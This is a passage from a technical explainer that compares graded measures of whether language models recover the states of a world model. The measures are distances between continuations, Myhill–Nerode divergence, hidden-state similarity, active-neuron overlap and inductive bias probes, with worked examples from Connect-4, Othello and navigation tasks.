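| Exact model, 12 against 21 (same board) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-exact model (refuses 11 after 21), 12 against 21 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact model, 21 against 11 (different boards) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
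| Uniform model, 21 against 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The near-exact model's compression score was 0 in one order and 1 in the other. Its distance is 0.25 in both orders, because a quarter of its games continue with 11 after history 12 and none do after history 21.

The distance is no harder to estimate than the compression score. It equals the average of max(0, 1 − P₂(x)/P₁(x)) over continuations x drawn after the first history, where P₁ and P₂ are the model's probabilities after the first and second histories. A tester can draw 30 continuations and compute each one's probability after both histories, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.09.

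Using a distance also removes the problem with probabilities near the threshold. The earlier probabilities of 0.0101 and 0.0099 add almost nothing to the distance, while 0.9 and 0.02 make it at least 0.88.

But the distance also counts differences in preference between legal moves. At the made-up corner, where the model gave north a probability of 0.55 and east 0.43 after one route, and north 0.98 and east 0.012 after the other, the distance for the next turn is 0.43. Both turns are legal, and they account for almost all of that distance. The perfect predictor of noisy shortest paths, which always goes north after route A but goes east 60% of the time after route B, has a distance of 0.6. The measure is fairer for the random-walk data, where a perfect predictor would have a distance of 0 for every compression pair.

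The distance depends heavily on the length of the continuations. For the earlier ten-slot model that treats history 21 as if it had led to (2, 0), the distance between 12 and 21 is about 0.002 after nine moves but 1 over a complete game. Shared continuations therefore affect the result again unless the tester uses long enough continuations.

Another common choice, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of P₁(x)/P₂(x) over continuations drawn after the first history. It adds up token by token, so a tester can report an average per token, but it is infinite if any continuation possible after the first history has zero probability after the second. For the near-exact model, it is half a bit for 21 against 12 and infinite for 12 against 21.

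*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) trains about 15,000 networks on samples from 2,100 random probabilistic automata and uses KL divergence to measure the distance between each network and the automaton that generated its data. This does not measure the distance between two histories. A large value shows that a network predicts badly, but not whether it splits states or merges them.

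### Divergence limits for following a rule

A definition by Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, comes closest to a graded version of compression and distinction. Their framework covers any rule that a finite automaton can express, and they suggest grammatical constraints and the avoidance of hateful language as uses. A model *(ε, δ)-matches* an automaton if it meets two conditions:

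- After any two histories that lead to the same state, its behaviour diverges by at most ε.
- After histories that lead to different states, it diverges by at least δ in the probability it gives to continuations that the automaton treats differently.

Here ε is a limit on divergence, not the acceptance threshold. Laufer and Kleinberg call their measure Myhill–Nerode Divergence and apply the framework to transformers trained on synthetic languages.

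The second condition is stricter than a large total variation distance. The model that plays only column 2 after history 11 but is exact after 21 has a distance of 0.5 for the next move. That difference doesn't count towards δ, because both columns are open on both boards and the automaton treats both next moves alike.

The definition also avoids empty boundaries. It doesn't depend on the order of the two states, so δ always has a continuation to measure.

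Neither condition penalizes a false difference between two different states, so the definition has no counterpart to distinction precision. The model that plays only column 2 after 11 could satisfy both conditions on these histories. The first condition also covers every history of a state, so a single unusual history can determine ε.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, apply a similar idea to ordinary prompts. They break down the variance in a language model's answers to test whether the model gives similar answers to equivalent prompts and different answers to prompts with different intents. The method doesn't require an automaton, but someone has to decide which prompts are equivalent.

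### Similarity of hidden states

A tester with access to the network can skip continuations altogether. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* includes a measure called *state-wise similarity*, which compares the final-layer vectors h₁ and h₂ that the network computes after two routes to the same corner with the same destination:

similarity = h₁ · h₂ / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

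This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It needs no acceptance threshold, and the network has to read each history only once.

For the shortest-path data in Manhattan, average similarity over 5,000 trials rose from 0.693 with ordinary training to 0.851 with the version of the new method that predicts eight tokens ahead. Compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, so large gains in similarity don't guarantee large gains in compression. The two measures also rank some models differently. Plain multi-token prediction with eight tokens had a similarity of 0.820 and a compression score of 0.114, while the new method with four tokens had 0.791 and 0.135, though this difference in compression is small enough to be due to chance.

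The Manhattan results don't include a similarity for different states, and without one a value like 0.693 is hard to interpret. Suppose every hidden vector has a shared part of length 1.5 and an individual part of length 1, and that the individual parts of different histories are at right angles. Any two histories then have a similarity of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, from the shared part alone. A tester can reduce this problem by subtracting the average vector first, as *World Modeling in Transformers* does for its intersection vectors.

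The smaller experiments in the multi-token paper do include comparisons with different states. The next table covers two kinds of 100-node network and three training methods, the last two of which predict four tokens ahead. "Same position" means two routes reach the same node at their next step. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the similarity for a full match minus the larger of the two similarities for a partial match.

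| Network and training | Same goal and position | Same goal only | Same position only | Neither | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Random, multi-token | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Random, new method | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Streets, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Streets, multi-token | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
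| Streets, new method | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

On the street network, the new method makes histories of the same state more alike and widens the gap in similarity between these and other histories. On the random network, it also makes same-state histories more alike, but it triples the similarity between histories that share only a goal, so the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.12. The paper calls the increases for different states minor, which does not fit these figures. Reporting only same-state similarity would make the new method look like a clear improvement on both networks.

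Different states can also have similar vectors because they share legal moves, so high similarity may not indicate a shared state. In the random-walk model, *World Modeling in Transformers* finds an average angle of 48.1° (a cosine of about 0.67) between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour's. For 91% of intersections, the vector is closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other group.

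Even if two histories have identical final vectors, only their next-token probabilities are guaranteed to match. A transformer computes later predictions from its stored vectors for the whole history, so the continuations can still differ. Different final vectors may also lead to the same accepted tokens.

### Overlap of active neurons

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, also look inside the network, and they name their measures *compression* and *distinction* too. They compare which neurons are active after two prompts. If N₁ and N₂ are the two sets of active neurons, the measures are:

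compression = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|, for prompts that lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|, for prompts that lead to different states

The *Jaccard index* is the number of neurons active in both prompts divided by the number active in at least one. Swapping the prompts does not change it, and it counts partial overlap, so it avoids the one-way check and the all-or-nothing rule of the original compression test.

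In the simplest of the three tasks, the model reads a list of numbers and writes the running total modulo 60 after each one. The other two tasks replace addition with harder operations on 60 elements. In each task, the previous state and the next input together determine the new state. There are 3,600 possible pairs of previous state and input, and 60 of them lead to each new state.

The researchers first looked for the parts of the network that matter by replacing one component's activity with its activity on another prompt and measuring how the answer changed. The late feed-forward layers had the largest effect at the position where the model writes its answer. In the last of these layers, the researchers could assign 90.0% of neurons to a particular state. Both overlap measures averaged close to 1 at every step.

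Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has recovered the automaton. The scores support this less strongly than they appear to, because the correct next token in these tasks is the name of the new state. Two prompts therefore require the same next token exactly when they lead to the same state, and neurons that only promote the correct token would produce the same overlap. This means the measure can't detect the main problem in the Connect-4 example, where a model confuses two states because they allow the same next moves.

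The prompts also contain the previous state, which the model has already written. When the researchers replaced that state with a wrong one, accuracy fell to 0.017. Replacing earlier states made almost no difference. The model was therefore computing one step from the last written state rather than reconstructing the state from the history. Training on prompts with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896, so a model can learn to rely less on the last written state.

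A model with high overlap could also fail on longer inputs. A version without explicit position encoding, trained on sequences of up to 20 elements, solved 99% of sequences of length 20, 52.7% of length 23 and none of length 30. A recurrent network, which updates a single internal state after each token, solved them all.

Sharing neurons also doesn't imply shared behaviour. The Jaccard index ignores how strongly each neuron fires, so two prompts could activate the same neurons in different proportions and produce different outputs. Conversely, two separate sets of neurons could have the same effect on the output. The replacement experiments show that the late layers affect the answer, but not that two prompts with a given overlap will have the same continuations.

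Distinction is particularly easy to score well on. If each prompt activated a random 150 of 3,000 neurons, two prompts would share about 7.5 of the roughly 292.5 neurons active in either. Distinction would be 0.97 even though the neurons carried no information about the state. Compression would be only 0.03, so the two measures are useful only together.

### Learning a new task from the state

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test what a model learns after further training. If it has organized its knowledge around the states of a world, they reason, it should learn new facts about those states from a few examples and apply them to every history of the same state. They call the test an *inductive bias probe*, because an inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. When the number of states is finite, the procedure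 is:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on a small set of histories, each with its state's label.
3. Let the model predict labels for other histories.
4. Repeat with new labels, and count how often pairs of histories get the same prediction.

Write m(x) for the predicted label of history x and φ(x) for its state. The two measures are:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

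D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB corresponds to compression and D-IB to distinction. A model that predicts the same label for every history has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, just as the uniform model does on the boundary scores. By these formulas, even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of about 0.5, since two different states get the same random label half the time. The published scores reach 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so they must already be rescaled.

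Inductive bias probes can separate a model's record of the state from how well it has learned the rules. In the earlier example, the Connect-4 model that counts disks correctly but treats each column as having four slots had a distinction recall of 0, the same as a model with no record of the state. It could still do well on a probe, because its count would allow it to learn a label for each board.

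The first of the two test worlds is a line of five positions, where each token stands for a step left, a step right or no move. The second is Othello. Each table cell gives R-IB, then D-IB. The standard errors are at most 0.034.

| Model | Line, untrained | Line, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent network | 0.35 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
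| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Mamba (state-space) | 0.26 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 (state-space) | 0.24 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

"Trained" means the model learned to predict next tokens before the probe. On the line, training raised R-IB for every model and D-IB for all but the transformer. In Othello, it raised R-IB for four of the five models but lowered D-IB for all five. Training on Othello games seems to have made the models treat histories more alike in general, including histories that lead to different boards.

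These Othello scores look much worse than the near-perfect boundary scores of the earlier model trained on random games, but they come from five different models, whose top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the earlier one. Even with the same model, both results could be right, because a model may allow the same moves after two games without using the board to learn something new.

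Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict useful learning. They trained the Othello models to answer three questions about the board, such as whether it has more black or white disks, and models with better scores learned to answer them better. They summarize the two scores with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which can be misleading. In Othello, the ratio is 3.1 for the trained recurrent network and 22.8 for the untrained one, because the untrained network's D-IB is so close to 1.

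The method's drawback is that a low score can come from the further training instead of the original model. The result may depend on the number of training examples and the length of training. Random labels are also unusual to learn. A network that represented the position on the line exactly, but tended to learn labels that change gradually from one position to the next, would often give neighbouring positions the same label and have a lower D-IB.

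A more general version of the probe addresses this by comparing the model with an *oracle*, a learner that has access to the true state and an allowed class of functions. For both the model and the oracle, it measures how well predictions for one input predict those for another across many small datasets. It also works when states are continuous and two histories rarely share exactly the same state.

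The researchers used this version on a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits. The model predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). After further training, however, it often treated orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities alike, and treated orbits with similar values differently. When the researchers trained it to predict the size of the gravitational force and fitted a formula to its predictions, they got a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. A learner with access to the true state gave the correct law every time.

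### Grouping states by their legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues divided pairs of different states into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones, and calculated D-IB for each group. For every model, on both the line and Othello, D-IB was significantly lower when the legal next moves were the same. So the models tend to carry over what they learn about one state to others that allow the same next moves.

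In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to predict the whole Othello board after each game. The predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board. In those cases, the models had recovered enough of the position to determine the legal next moves.

This resembles the conflation that the distinction test was designed to detect, but it doesn't prove that the models can't distinguish the states. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. A model could track the position exactly and still learn new labels mainly from whether the agent is at an end. The models' perfect next-token score doesn't show whether they distinguish the states, because a model that always predicted staying put, which is legal everywhere, would also score 100%.

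Distinction recall for positions 2 and 3 would help decide between these explanations. Moving left twice is illegal from position 2 but legal from position 3. A model that accepts this sequence only from position 3 distinguishes the two positions, even if it gives them the same label in a new task.
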